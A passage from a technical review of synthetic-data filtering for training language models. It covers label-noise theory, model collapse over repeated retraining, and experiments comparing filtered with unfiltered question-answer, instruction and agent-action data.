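Other results support the factor (1 − 2*e*)². *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives bounds for clean and noisy labels that differ by exactly this factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, which holds even for learners that run on quantum computers. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) covers classifiers that take a majority vote among nearby examples. With enough data and a suitable number of voters, random label flips harm such a classifier as much as multiplying the dataset's size by (1 − 2*e*)².

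For a set with *G* good and *B* bad pairs, the rule becomes (*G* − *B*)²/(*G* + *B*). The table applies it to the 10,000-pair example, using the two earlier settings and a weak filter that removes 30% of the bad pairs and 20% of the good ones.

| Training set | Good pairs | Bad pairs | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Filtered | 6,400 | 600 | about 4,800 |
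| Stricter threshold | 4,000 | 200 | about 3,400 |
| Weak filter | 6,400 | 1,400 | about 3,200 |
| Random 7,000 | 5,600 | 1,400 | about 2,500 |
| Lowest-rated 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 | about 13 |

The original filter raises the value of the data by a third. The stricter filter leaves a purer set, but it discards half of the good pairs, so the set is worth slightly less than the unfiltered data. The weak filter also lowers the data's value, even though it reduces the share of bad pairs from 20% to 18%.

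A comparison with a random sample of the same size would not reveal that harm, because 7,800 random pairs are only about as useful as 2,800 clean ones.

If only 500 of the 10,000 pairs are bad, the unfiltered set is as useful as 8,100 clean pairs, and the original filter reduces that to about 7,200. By this rule, the filter helps only if more than about 10% of the pairs are bad.

The margins in the table are less certain than the decimals suggest. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, propose valuing labels by mutual information, a measure of how much a noisy label reveals about the true one. For two equally common classes, that makes each example worth

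1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

clean ones. By this formula, the unfiltered set is worth about 2,800 clean pairs, the filtered set 4,000 and the weakly filtered set 2,500, so the order of these three is unchanged. But the set left by the stricter threshold is worth 3,000, which now puts it ahead of the unfiltered set.

### When less data is better

The calculation treats all good pairs as equally useful. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) also accounts for how difficult each example is. Its rater can keep easy examples, which lie far from the rater's class boundary, or hard ones, which lie close to it. The rater can also reject examples whose labels differ from the ones it would assign. The filter of Feng and colleagues is the special case that checks labels but ignores difficulty.

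They compared selecting hard examples with selecting at random for strong and weak generators, each with small and large datasets. In three of the four combinations, the student did best with all the data. Keeping a small set of hard examples was best only when the generator was excellent and data was abundant. They also proved that an excellent rater that must keep a fixed share of a very large dataset should keep the hard examples from an excellent generator and the easy ones from a poor generator.

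A test on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fits this pattern. An image classifier generated labels and selected which to keep. Selecting easy examples worked better when the classifier had trained on 160,000 images, but selecting hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one published comparison, a student model trained on 1,000 selected examples reached 56.7% accuracy, against 53.3% when trained on the full set of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, accuracy in other published results rises from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the conflict to the underlying model being strong on typical problems and weak on the hardest ones. This is plausible, but the training sets come from different projects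 and differ in more than size, so the comparison does not test the theory.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak filters. It models a large, well-trained network as a weighted vote in which each training example supports its own answer, and examples more similar to the question count more. In this model, filtering improves the prediction for a question if it keeps a larger share of the similar examples with the right answer than of those with a wrong one. The weak filter meets this condition because it keeps 80% of the good pairs and 70% of the bad. The vote depends only on proportions, so losing examples does no harm until hardly any similar ones remain, which can happen when a filter removes 99% of the data.

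These models give different predictions for the weak filter because they differ in how scarce they assume examples are. The filter slightly improves the mix of examples, which helps a student that already has more than enough of every kind. If the student still needs more examples, losing the good pairs that the filter discards can hurt it more than removing the bad pairs helps.

### Retraining in rounds

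If a developer uses a trained student as the next generator, filters its output and trains again, a rater's faults can accumulate. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze this loop for linear regression, where each answer is a weighted sum of the question's features plus random noise. The student must estimate the true weights θ\*.

The rater has its own estimate θ_c, which may be wrong, and accepts an answer *y* to a question *x* if

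|*y* − *x*·θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c.

That is, the answer must be close enough to the one the rater's weights would give. A smaller *r* makes the rater stricter, and the constant σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the rater's bias.

The first student model learns from real data, and its estimate is off by a random amount. In the next round, the filter discards answers far from the rater's own, which pulls the new estimate towards the rater's value, θ_c. This reduces the random error but adds the rater's bias. One round of retraining helps if the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias.

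For an unbiased rater and a single weight, the condition is simple. Let *n*₀ be the number of real examples, *n*₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones and *m* a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the filter removes more random error. Apart from a common factor and small terms, the error is 1/*n*₀ before the round and *m*/*n*₁ + *m*²/*n*₀ after it. The round therefore helps if

*n*₁ > *m* *n*₀ / (1 − *m*²).

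When *m* = 0.5, two thirds as many accepted examples as real ones are enough, but when *m* = 0.9, almost five times as many accepted examples as real ones are needed. A biased rater adds error that no amount of synthetic data can remove.

If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the influence of the real data fades over many rounds and the student's estimate converges to the rater's estimate, θ_c. A stricter rater speeds up this convergence but does not change the limit. Retraining therefore improves accuracy in the long run only if the rater's estimate is closer to the truth than the first student's was. With a mildly biased rater, accuracy can improve for several rounds and then level off or decline.

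Yi and colleagues criticize the earlier theory for treating generator errors as random label flips. In their own model, accuracy changes smoothly instead of jumping from 100% to 0%. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a related regression model with an explicit threshold. In that model, the student's error depends on how many examples are accepted and how the accepted questions are distributed.

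Experiments with neural networks show the early gains and the plateau. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, its score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The rater that selected the images had been trained on 60,000 real images, so the loop passed on information that the first generator lacked. Raters trained on fewer images led to an earlier plateau or to worse images. In a 15-round test on news summaries, scores rose and then leveled off with a filter, but only fluctuated without one. The rater again had an advantage, because it compared each summary with a human-written one.

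Even a filter that selects accurate examples can make the data less varied. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as the loss of variety over repeated rounds. It models the data as a Gaussian distribution and uses the variance to measure variety. The variance eventually falls to zero if each round replaces the old data with new samples, but it stabilizes if each round adds new samples to the old ones. When 200 samples are added per round, the variance settles on average at about 99% of its original value.

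Biased selection removes this protection. Qiao and colleagues consider a rater that keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, as a hospital might if it judged synthetic records by their similarity to its own patients. They prove that the data's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero, even though all the old data stays in the set. After *t* rounds, the variance is at most proportional to *t*^(−ψ), where ψ is now a constant that measures how much selection narrows the data.

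A one-dimensional case shows where the power law comes from. Suppose the target is already the average and the rater keeps the middle half of the samples. The kept samples have 14% of the full variance. In round *t* they make up a share 1/(*t* + 1) of the accumulated data, so the total variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.86/(*t* + 1). Multiplying these factors over many rounds gives a variance proportional to *t*^(−0.86), which falls about sevenfold between rounds 10 and 100.

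This result depends on the rater always preferring the same kind of example. A correctness filter that accepted easy and hard questions equally often would not cause the decline, but raters that reject more hard questions or favor a certain length come closer to causing it. A single round of filtering causes only the first step of the decline.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Language models make systematic errors. A generator that misunderstands a rule gets most questions about that rule wrong, and the overall error rate can hide this. Suppose that 5% of the pairs concern one regulation and 60% of those are wrong in the same way. Only 3% of all pairs are bad, so by the exchange rate, 10,000 of them are worth more than 8,800 clean ones. But a student will probably learn the wrong version of the regulation, and more data from the same generator will not correct it. Cannings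 and colleagues show that, if the error rate varies from question to question but not between the classes, their guarantee requires it to stay below one half for practically every question, not just on average.

An adversary can do even more damage. Diochnos presents a proof in which the adversary may replace both the question and the answer in a random share of the examples. If that share is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε. For a 5% error rate, the limit is 4.8% of the examples. The adversary succeeds by concentrating on one rare kind of question, where a few false examples can balance the true ones. Generator errors that cluster on a rare topic have a similar effect, even though no adversary chose them.

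Other departures make errors less harmful than the exchange rate implies. Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) show in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* that labels can carry as much information as the true ones when mistakes occur only because the questions are ambiguous. Errors also do less harm when there are many possible answers. Guan and colleagues replaced half of the labels on images of handwritten digits with a random wrong digit, and the test error rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%. Labels that are wrong half of the time are worthless in a two-class problem, but with ten classes the correct digit was still by far the most common label for each kind of image.

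The student also learns to reproduce the whole generated answer, which may be two hundred words long, rather than a single label. If one number in the answer is wrong, the rest can still teach correct facts, sound intermediate steps or a useful format. The exchange rate treats the whole pair as evidence for the wrong answer, so it probably overstates the harm of such errors and the benefit of removing them.

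Finally, the simplest of these models assume a student with no prior knowledge, while a language model already has knowledge before fine-tuning that the new data can damage. Feng and colleagues tested this with the eigenvalue task, using a looser 2% tolerance. They fine-tuned a model with 93% accuracy on a million answers from a generator with about 66%. Its accuracy fell to 75.6% on the unfiltered answers and to 82.1% on answers selected by rejection sampling, which discards those that fail a check. The filter prevented part of the damage, but the model would have been more accurate without the fine-tuning.

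## Experiments that compare filtered with unfiltered question-answer data

In theory, a filter improves accuracy when many pairs are bad and lowers it when few are. Several teams have tested this on question-answer pairs written from source passages by training one student on filtered pairs and another on unfiltered pairs. Most of their tests use reading comprehension, in which the student receives a passage and finds the answer in it. The teams report F1 and exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

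### Early filters for reading comprehension

Round-trip filtering first proved useful on very poor data. For *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, a team at Google ran two generators over 8 million passages. The round-trip check kept 2.4 million question-answer pairs from one generator and 3.2 million from the other. The team inspected 90 pairs by hand, and 39% of the kept pairs were correct, compared with 16% of the discarded ones. If about 35% of all pairs passed, the filter raised the share of correct pairs from roughly 24% to 39% but discarded more than 40% of the correct ones.

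The student models trained first on synthetic pairs and then on SQuAD 2.0, a large set of questions written by people. Those that started with filtered pairs reached a higher exact-match score than those that started with the same number of unfiltered pairs, even though most of the pairs the filter kept were wrong. The later training on human-written questions may have corrected some of what the students learned from the wrong pairs.

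Shakeri and colleagues tested their likelihood filter with three generators. The first writes the answer before the question, and the second writes the question first. The third also writes the question first, but rereads the passage with the question before answering. Each generator wrote ten pairs per passage for 100,000 passages, and the filter kept the five with the highest likelihood for each passage. The students trained only on synthetic pairs. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, filtering raised exact match from 46.9% to 47.8% with the answer-first generator, lowered it from 50.7% to 49.8% with the question-first generator, and raised it from 47.1% to 52.6% with the rereading generator. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, filtering lowered F1 with all three.

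Most of the 5.5-point gain with the rereading generator came from using fewer pairs per passage, not from the filter's choice of pairs. In another experiment in the same paper, this generator wrote only five pairs per passage and the team kept all of them. The student's exact match was then 52.2% and its F1 was 66.2, compared with 52.6% and 65.6 for the best five of ten. Selection did add 2.4 points of exact match when the students also trained on human-written questions. Choosing the best five of twenty gave worse results than choosing from ten, perhaps because the top pairs were too similar.

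Round-trip and likelihood filters both measure how predictable an answer is, which is only indirectly related to its value for training. *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (Yue, Yao and Sun, 2022) trains a rater to predict that value. The rater assigns a selection probability to each of 80 question-answer pairs, and a student model trains briefly on a random sample drawn with those probabilities. The rater's reward is the change in the student's exact-match score on 1,000 human-labeled questions, so when the score rises, the rater becomes more likely to select similar pairs. The student is then reset, and the cycle repeats 2,000 times.

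The finished rater scores all the synthetic pairs, and the top 60% go into the training set. The table gives the students' F1 on four datasets. All of these students also trained on the 1,000 human-labeled questions.

| Filter | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Round-trip | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Likelihood | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
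| Learned value | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |

Filtering with the learned rater gave higher accuracy than using the unfiltered set on all four datasets. The round-trip filter gave lower accuracy than the unfiltered set on Natural Questions, and the likelihood filter did so on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When Yue and colleagues kept increasing shares of the pairs, starting with those the learned rater scored highest, accuracy rose until they kept 60% or 70% and then fell as they added the lowest-rated pairs.

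Three annotators checked 200 question-answer pairs, marking which questions matched their answers and which of those asked for more than a simple fact. The learned rater kept 59% of these harder valid questions, compared with 52% for the likelihood filter and 48% for the round-trip filter. The three filters had similar precision, which suggests that the learned rater did better mainly because it discarded fewer useful questions.

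A stronger generator did not make round-trip filtering more reliable. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, GPT-4 imitated one or two real examples to write both new passages and question-answer pairs. On CovidQA, which has about 2,000 questions on COVID-19, filtering raised exact match from 30.8% to 31.9% when GPT-4 was given one example and lowered it from 31.2% to 30.8% when it was given two. On PolicyQA, which has about 12,000 questions, filtering lowered exact match by 1.4 and 0.5 points. The researchers suspect that a model trained on this many real questions gains more from variety than from cleaner synthetic pairs. Their third test set, TechQA, has only nine questions, so one answer changes exact match by 11 points.

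### ALoFTRAG: a large change from few discarded pairs

In a much broader test, *ALoFTRAG* (Devine, 2025) compared training with and without a filter for question-answer pairs on 20 datasets in 26 languages. The task is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from several passages supplied by a search system. The model also has to cite the number of the passage that contains the answer.

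Qwen2-7B generates the data, rates it and is then trained on it. The model first rates every passage for useful information and writes one question and answer from each passage that scores at least 8 out of 10. It then rates the question and the answer separately, with the passage as context, and keeps the pair if both score at least 8. A search model adds the nine other passages most similar to the question. Qwen2-7B then trains on this data for one epoch, learning to pick out the right passage and then answer.

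For the test, Devine used each dataset's original questions with up to ten passages, always including the right one. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows averages over the 20 datasets.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.0% | 69.4% |
| Passage filter and pair filter | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Pair filter only | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Passage filter only | 78.7% | 82.9% |

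Removing the pair filter raised citation accuracy on all 20 datasets and answer accuracy on 14 of them. Devine concludes that the filter discards useful data, and the published code now skips it by default.

The filter discarded so few pairs that this conclusion is hard to accept without further evidence. On average, 2.4% of questions and 1.4% of answers scored too low, so the filter removed at most 3.8% of the pairs. Training on the other 96% raised citation accuracy by 8.3 points. If the discarded pairs alone were responsible for the further 5.2 points, each would have affected accuracy about 16 times as much as a kept pair. For NarrativeQA, which has 355 passages, the filter would have removed about 13 pairs at the average rate, yet citation accuracy differed by 10.8 points.

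Random variation between training runs is not a good explanation either, because chance alone would raise citation accuracy on all 20 datasets only about once in a million attempts. The difference between the two conditions is probably systematic.

The generator writes each question from a known passage, so the citation label is correct even if the answer is wrong. A pair with a bad answer can still teach the student to cite, which may partly explain why the discarded pairs help. Removing the passage filter raised citation accuracy and lowered answer accuracy, which fits this explanation. However, correct labels don't explain why so few of the discarded pairs would help so much.

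The same code processes every dataset, so an unintended difference between the runs, such as the order of the training examples or a software setting, could also recur on all of them. Devine could test this by discarding a random 4% of the pairs instead of the lowest-rated ones and repeating the training with several random seeds. If citation accuracy fell by as much, the ratings would not be the cause.

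Citation accuracy changed more than answer accuracy partly because models often answer correctly while citing the wrong passage. This happened in 10.1% of cases with both filters and in 6.3% without the pair filter. Thus 3.8 points of the 5.2-point improvement in citation accuracy came on questions the student could already answer.

Filtering had the opposite effect on citations in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), which used a language model to filter annotations from a customer-support system. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search component and 34.5% of those for the answer generator. Filtering improved citation accuracy and raised search recall, the share of relevant documents found, by 3.8 percentage points, with little effect on other measures. Unlike Devine's automatic labels, support annotations can point to the wrong source, and a filter can remove these errors.

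### Planted errors and repaired pairs

Devine does not report how many of the discarded pairs were bad. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted errors in their data to measure this. Three Qwen3 generators, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote about 8,000 pairs from 1,500 passages of contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. About a fifth of the pairs contained a planted error.

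A question-answer pair passed if it scored at least 0.8 on the grounded check and at least 0.7 from the rubric judge, which rates qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without seeing the passage. About 58% of pairs passed both checks with a 14B judge, but only 33% to 42% did with a 35B judge, mainly because the larger model gave lower rubric scores.

The table shows how many of the planted faults the checks caught with the 35B judge.

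| Planted fault | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contradicts the passage | 29.5% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Answer relies on the model's memory | 34.0% | 49.5% | 78.4% |
| Content does not fit the domain | 37.3% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| Poor question | 26.3% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Most poor questions passed, whichever model wrote them. The low rates for the smallest generator may be due more to how the faults were planted than to the judge. In CuratorKIT, the library from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the generator can write the faulty answers, and a 1.7B model may often fail to produce the fault it is prompted to write.

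The team also tested the checks on FaithDial, a set of chatbot replies labeled for faithfulness to a source. With the 35B judge, the grounded check accepted 64% of the faithful replies, and 59% of the replies it accepted were faithful. Both figures fell by 2 to 3 percentage points when the judge received a passage found by search instead of the original one.

Without any source, the rubric judge accepted 14% of the faithful replies, and 27% of the replies it accepted were faithful. A smaller judge accepted 45% of the faithful replies, but only 21% of the replies it accepted were faithful. The rubric therefore cannot replace a faithfulness check, although it may still detect other faults, such as an unhelpful answer.

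The team tried to repair the rejected pairs instead of discarding them. If an answer narrowly failed the grounded check, the generator tried again at several temperatures, which control how random its output is. If the answer failed badly, the generator first received a stricter prompt to use only the passage. As a last resort, the generator wrote a new question. A pair that failed the rubric got one rewrite aimed at its weakest quality. With the 14B judge, repair raised the number of accepted pairs across the three generators from 14,047 to 19,940.

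The reported results do not show that repair catches more planted errors than a simpler method that generates a new answer up to five times. For the 8B generator, the reported rates are 89.3% for repair and 48.7% for simple retries, but they appear to measure different things. Repair supposedly also rejected 29.3% of the pairs without planted errors. At those rates, at most 71% of all pairs could have passed, but 88.5% did, so the repair figures seem to count repaired pairs as rejected. The figures for simple retries, by contrast, are consistent with the 72.2% of pairs that finally passed.

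### What the fine-tuned students gained

To find out whether the checks help a student, Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model on each set of pairs and tested it on 1,400 generated questions. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has *L* words, then

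precision = *L* / number of words in the student's answer,

recall = *L* / number of words in the reference answer,

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, not whether the answer is correct. If the reference is "The notice period is thirty days," the wrong answer "The notice period is ninety days" matches five of the six words in order and scores 0.83. The correct answer "Thirty days" scores only 0.5, because its precision is 1 but its recall is one third. A student model can therefore raise its score by matching the style and length of the reference answers without getting more questions right.

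| Training set | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.523 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| Grounded check only | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| Rubric judge only | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Both checks | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| Both checks, with repair | 0.538 | 0.560 | 0.559 |

Using both checks raised ROUGE-L by 0.016 with the 1.7B generator and by 0.003 with each of the two larger ones. The team writes that differences of 0.002 to 0.010 between training sets from the same generator are plausibly noise, and that range includes both 0.003 gains.

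The gain with the 1.7B generator looks more convincing, because all four filtered sets scored well above the unfiltered one and within about 0.002 of each other. But all four comparisons use the same unfiltered student, so one unlucky training run could account for the whole gain. The 8B results also give reason for caution, because adding repaired pairs lowered the score by 0.018, slightly more than the largest gain from filtering.

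Without any filter, replacing the 1.7B generator with the 8B one raised ROUGE-L by 0.051, about three times the best gain from filtering.

The sizes of the training sets also limit how useful these results are to a developer deciding whether to filter. The students given unfiltered data trained on only about 3,000 pairs, to match the size of most of the filtered sets, but a developer who skipped the filter could have trained on all 8,000.

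### Smaller comparisons from 2026

*IndicIPR-QA*, which covers Indian intellectual property law, filtered its question-answer pairs with nine simple rules instead of a judge. Two limits on answer length accounted for nearly all the rejections. The 4,689 pairs that passed scored 82.8 F1, below the 83.4 for unfiltered data. A separate selection step then reduced them to 4,462, ranking them by question and answer length while keeping the different parts of the law represented. This smaller set scored 84.1, which is 0.67 points above the unfiltered data, so whether filtering helped depends on whether the selection step counts as part of the filter.

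The rules lowered F1 by 0.7 points, and the selection step raised it by 1.3. Both changes are small for a test of 344 questions, where 0.7 points is about two answers. Each score comes from a single training run, and dropping only the answer-length rule raised F1 slightly. The test questions had passed the same rules and selection step, which may have favored the student trained on pairs that had passed both.

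Filtering with a judge made little difference in *FineInstructions*. It raised accuracy on one benchmark from 30.1% to 31.7% with a smaller source corpus and lowered it from 33.3% to 33.0% with a larger one.

### Where filtering helped

The quality of the unfiltered pairs explains part of the pattern. Round-trip filtering helped when only about a quarter of the pairs were correct, and the two checks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues helped most with their weakest generator. Qwen2-7B gave low ratings to fewer than 4% of its own pairs, so its filter had little to improve if those ratings were roughly right. But quality does not explain every result. Shakeri and colleagues write that their weakest generator benefited most from filtering, but in their results the largest gain on Natural Questions came with their best generator.

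A rater also seems to need information that the generator did not have. Yue and colleagues' learned rater, the only one to improve F1 on all four of their datasets, was trained on a student model's results on human-labeled questions. GPT-4 and Qwen2-7B filtered question-answer pairs they had generated themselves, with mixed or negative effects. Both had access to the source passage, but this was not enough, because a passage can reveal an unsupported answer but not whether the student would learn from the question.

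The learned rater also kept more of the hard questions that a round-trip check tends to discard. Keeping them may be as important as finding errors, because a student model can often learn the most from them.

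## Experiments that move the threshold or train on the lowest-rated examples

Most of the experiments so far used a single threshold, so they don't show whether a stricter or looser filter would have worked better, or whether the discarded examples were harmful or merely less useful than the rest. Other researchers have trained students at several thresholds, on separate bands of the rating scale, or on the lowest-rated examples alone. Many of them used general instructions, such as requests for a list or an explanation, instead of questions about a source text.

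### AlpaGasus and its two thresholds

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, without a source or reference answer to check it against.

A threshold of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples (18%), and one of 4.0 kept about 39,000 (75%). Roughly 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, therefore scored exactly 4.0. One of them explains how commercial banks differ from investment banks. ChatGPT rated it "mostly accurate" but in need of more detail and more specific examples. An answer that scored 2.0 responds to a request for a company logo with only a placeholder for missing output. If these examples are typical, raising the threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 mainly removes answers that are correct but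 lack detail.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the students' answers to 730 instructions from four test sets, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. Students trained on the 9,229 top-rated examples beat those trained on all 52,002 on every test set at both model sizes. They also beat students trained on 9,229 examples chosen at random. With the looser threshold, which kept 39,000 examples, a 7B student did better than the full-data student on two test sets and no better on the other two.

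People compared the two 13B students on 160 of the instructions, with three participants voting on each. The student trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons and the one trained on the full set won 33, with 64 ties, and a lead that large would rarely arise by chance.

However, these comparisons may favor the filter. The instructions to GPT-4 list level of detail as a criterion, and ChatGPT also deducted half a point from many answers for lacking detail. The filter may therefore have selected examples that teach the style that scores well on the test. Tests with fixed answers are less prone to this problem, and Chen and colleagues ran four of them: BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects).

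| Student and training set | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9,229 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, filtered | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, full set | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, random 9,229 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, filtered | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, full set | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

Students trained on the filtered set scored higher on three of the four tests, but by small margins. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, they solved only one more task than students trained on randomly chosen examples. On MMLU, students trained on the full set beat those trained on the filtered set by 2.1 points at 7B and 1.8 at 13B. These are the widest gaps between filtered and full data in the table, and MMLU is the largest test, with about 14,000 questions, so they are less likely to be noise than the filtered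 set's gains on the other tests.

The filtered students beat the random ones on MMLU, so filtering by rating selected useful examples even for this test. They probably trained on too little data. All the 7B students went through their data three times, so the one with the full set received about 1,220 updates and the one with the filtered set about 220.

The filter also changed the mix of skills by discarding 88% of the 718 coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the student's weakness in code generation to this. When they applied the same rater to GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, filtering helped on two of the four test sets and made little difference on the others. This fits the pattern that filtering helps less when the generator is better.

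These experiments don't show which threshold is best. The judged tests compare only two thresholds and the full set, and the benchmarks cover only two of those three. Accuracy might peak when between 18% and 75% of the examples are kept, but no threshold on ChatGPT's half-point scale keeps a share in that range. In later studies, selecting examples by similar ratings has often done no better than random selection.

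### Sweeps over more thresholds

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) tested five thresholds on a different kind of data, the clicks and keystrokes of an AI agent doing tasks on websites. OpenAI's computer-use model generated the actions. Another model, o4-mini, scored each one from 0 to 10, lowering the score if it could identify a more effective action. Student models with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the actions that passed, while the rejected ones stayed in their input as context. Every student trained on 100,000 actions, so the threshold changed the quality of the data but not the quantity.

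*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and web search, compares levels of filtering on one pool of fine-tuning data. The broad filter removed examples that a model had marked for review or deletion, and the strict filter kept only those that passed every check. The table gives the success rate on web tasks for the website actions and the mean score on six benchmarks for the fine-tuning pool.

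| Data | Threshold | Training examples | Share kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website actions | 2 | 100,000 | not reported | 29.7 |
| Website actions | 4 | 100,000 | not reported | 40.2 |
| Website actions | 5 | 100,000 | not reported | 43.3 |
| Website actions | 6 | 100,000 | not reported | 41.3 |
| Website actions | 8 | 100,000 | not reported | 42.5 |
| Fine-tuning pool | Broad | 1.83 million | 88% | 68.0 |
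| Fine-tuning pool | Strict | 1.15 million | 55% | 68.8 |

Nearly all of the gain on website actions came from raising the threshold from 2 to 5. Above 5, success changed by only a point or two, with no clear direction. When the students had four attempts at each task, the threshold of 4 did best (64.9%) and the threshold of 8 somewhat worse (62.7%). Holding the training set at a constant size also makes the strict thresholds look better than they would in practice, where a developer would end up with fewer actions or have to pay for more. He and colleagues chose 5 partly for this reason.

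They also tested the filter on a fixed pool of 97,000 actions from successful attempts, of which 46,000 passed. Training on only those 46,000, rather than all 97,000, raised the success rate from 29.9% to 39.6%. On 100 actions that the team labeled by hand, the rater, o4-mini, accepted 11 of the 48 bad ones (23%) and rejected 16 of the 52 good ones (31%). Even with these error rates, the filter roughly halves the share of bad actions when nearly half are bad to begin with.

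The two filters in *ZGCM-1* differ much less. The strict filter gave a mean score 0.85 points higher than the broad one, with 37.5% fewer examples. BBH rose by 3.5 points, but MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 2.2, so a developer who cared mostly about mathematics would have preferred the broad filter.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold to separate hard model-written instructions from easy ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.0 increased the student's BBH score from 26.5 to 32.0, but raising it further to 2.0 lowered the score slightly, to 31.3. Scores on two other test sets also rose and then fell. The paper attributes the decline to less variety among the hard instructions. If so, a strict threshold could lower accuracy even if the rater made no mistakes.

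Because judges differ in severity, the same threshold can keep very different shares of the data. For *Bagpiper* (2026), a model that handles audio tasks, the developers kept examples whose average score on five criteria was above 3. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, this removed the lowest-scoring quarter. GPT-OSS-120B gave three quarters of the same examples at least 4.75, and with its scores the threshold would have kept them all.

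Even with one judge, the retention rate can be sensitive to the threshold. Half of Qwen's scores lay between 3.00 and 3.38, so raising the threshold by less than 0.4 would have cut the retention rate from 75% to about 25%. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the GPT-OSS judges separated examples better, so which judge does this well evidently also depends on the material and the rubric.

### Training on the lowest-rated examples

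A threshold sweep shows how removing more of the low-rated examples from the training set changes accuracy. Training on those examples alone is a harsher test. Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Quality Matters* on two synthetic datasets for training models to use software tools. Each example pairs a request with the sequence of tool calls that should fulfill it. ToolBench has 125,000 examples, some of which need five calls, and ToolAlpaca has 4,200 simpler ones.

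In one of its two rating methods, the team had ChatGPT check six criteria, including whether the request contained all the necessary details and whether the calls used the right values. Asking ChatGPT directly worked badly for some criteria. It caught only 36% of the ToolBench requests with missing details this way, but 84% when asked to extract the details one by one.

The other rating, called in-context evaluation, estimates an example's usefulness. The future student model receives the example in its prompt, then attempts seven handwritten tasks. The example's score depends on how closely the model's tool calls match the correct ones. This rating agrees only partly with human judgments of correctness.

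The table gives the percentage of test requests that each student handled adequately.

| Training set | ToolBench, 10,000 examples | ToolAlpaca, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest usefulness scores | 24% | 48% |
| Random | 35% | 48% |
| Highest usefulness scores | 43% | 54% |
| Passed all six checks | 52% | 54% |
| Passed all six, with high usefulness | 54% | 55% |
| Full set (73,000 and 4,200 examples) | 45% | 56% |

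On ToolBench, a student trained on the lowest-scoring examples scored 11 points lower than one trained on random examples, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. On ToolAlpaca, training on the lowest-scoring examples did no harm relative to a random sample. The ToolAlpaca result is much weaker evidence, partly because the test has only 100 requests. The lowest 2,000 examples also make up nearly half of ToolAlpaca, whereas the lowest 10,000 in ToolBench are the bottom 8%.

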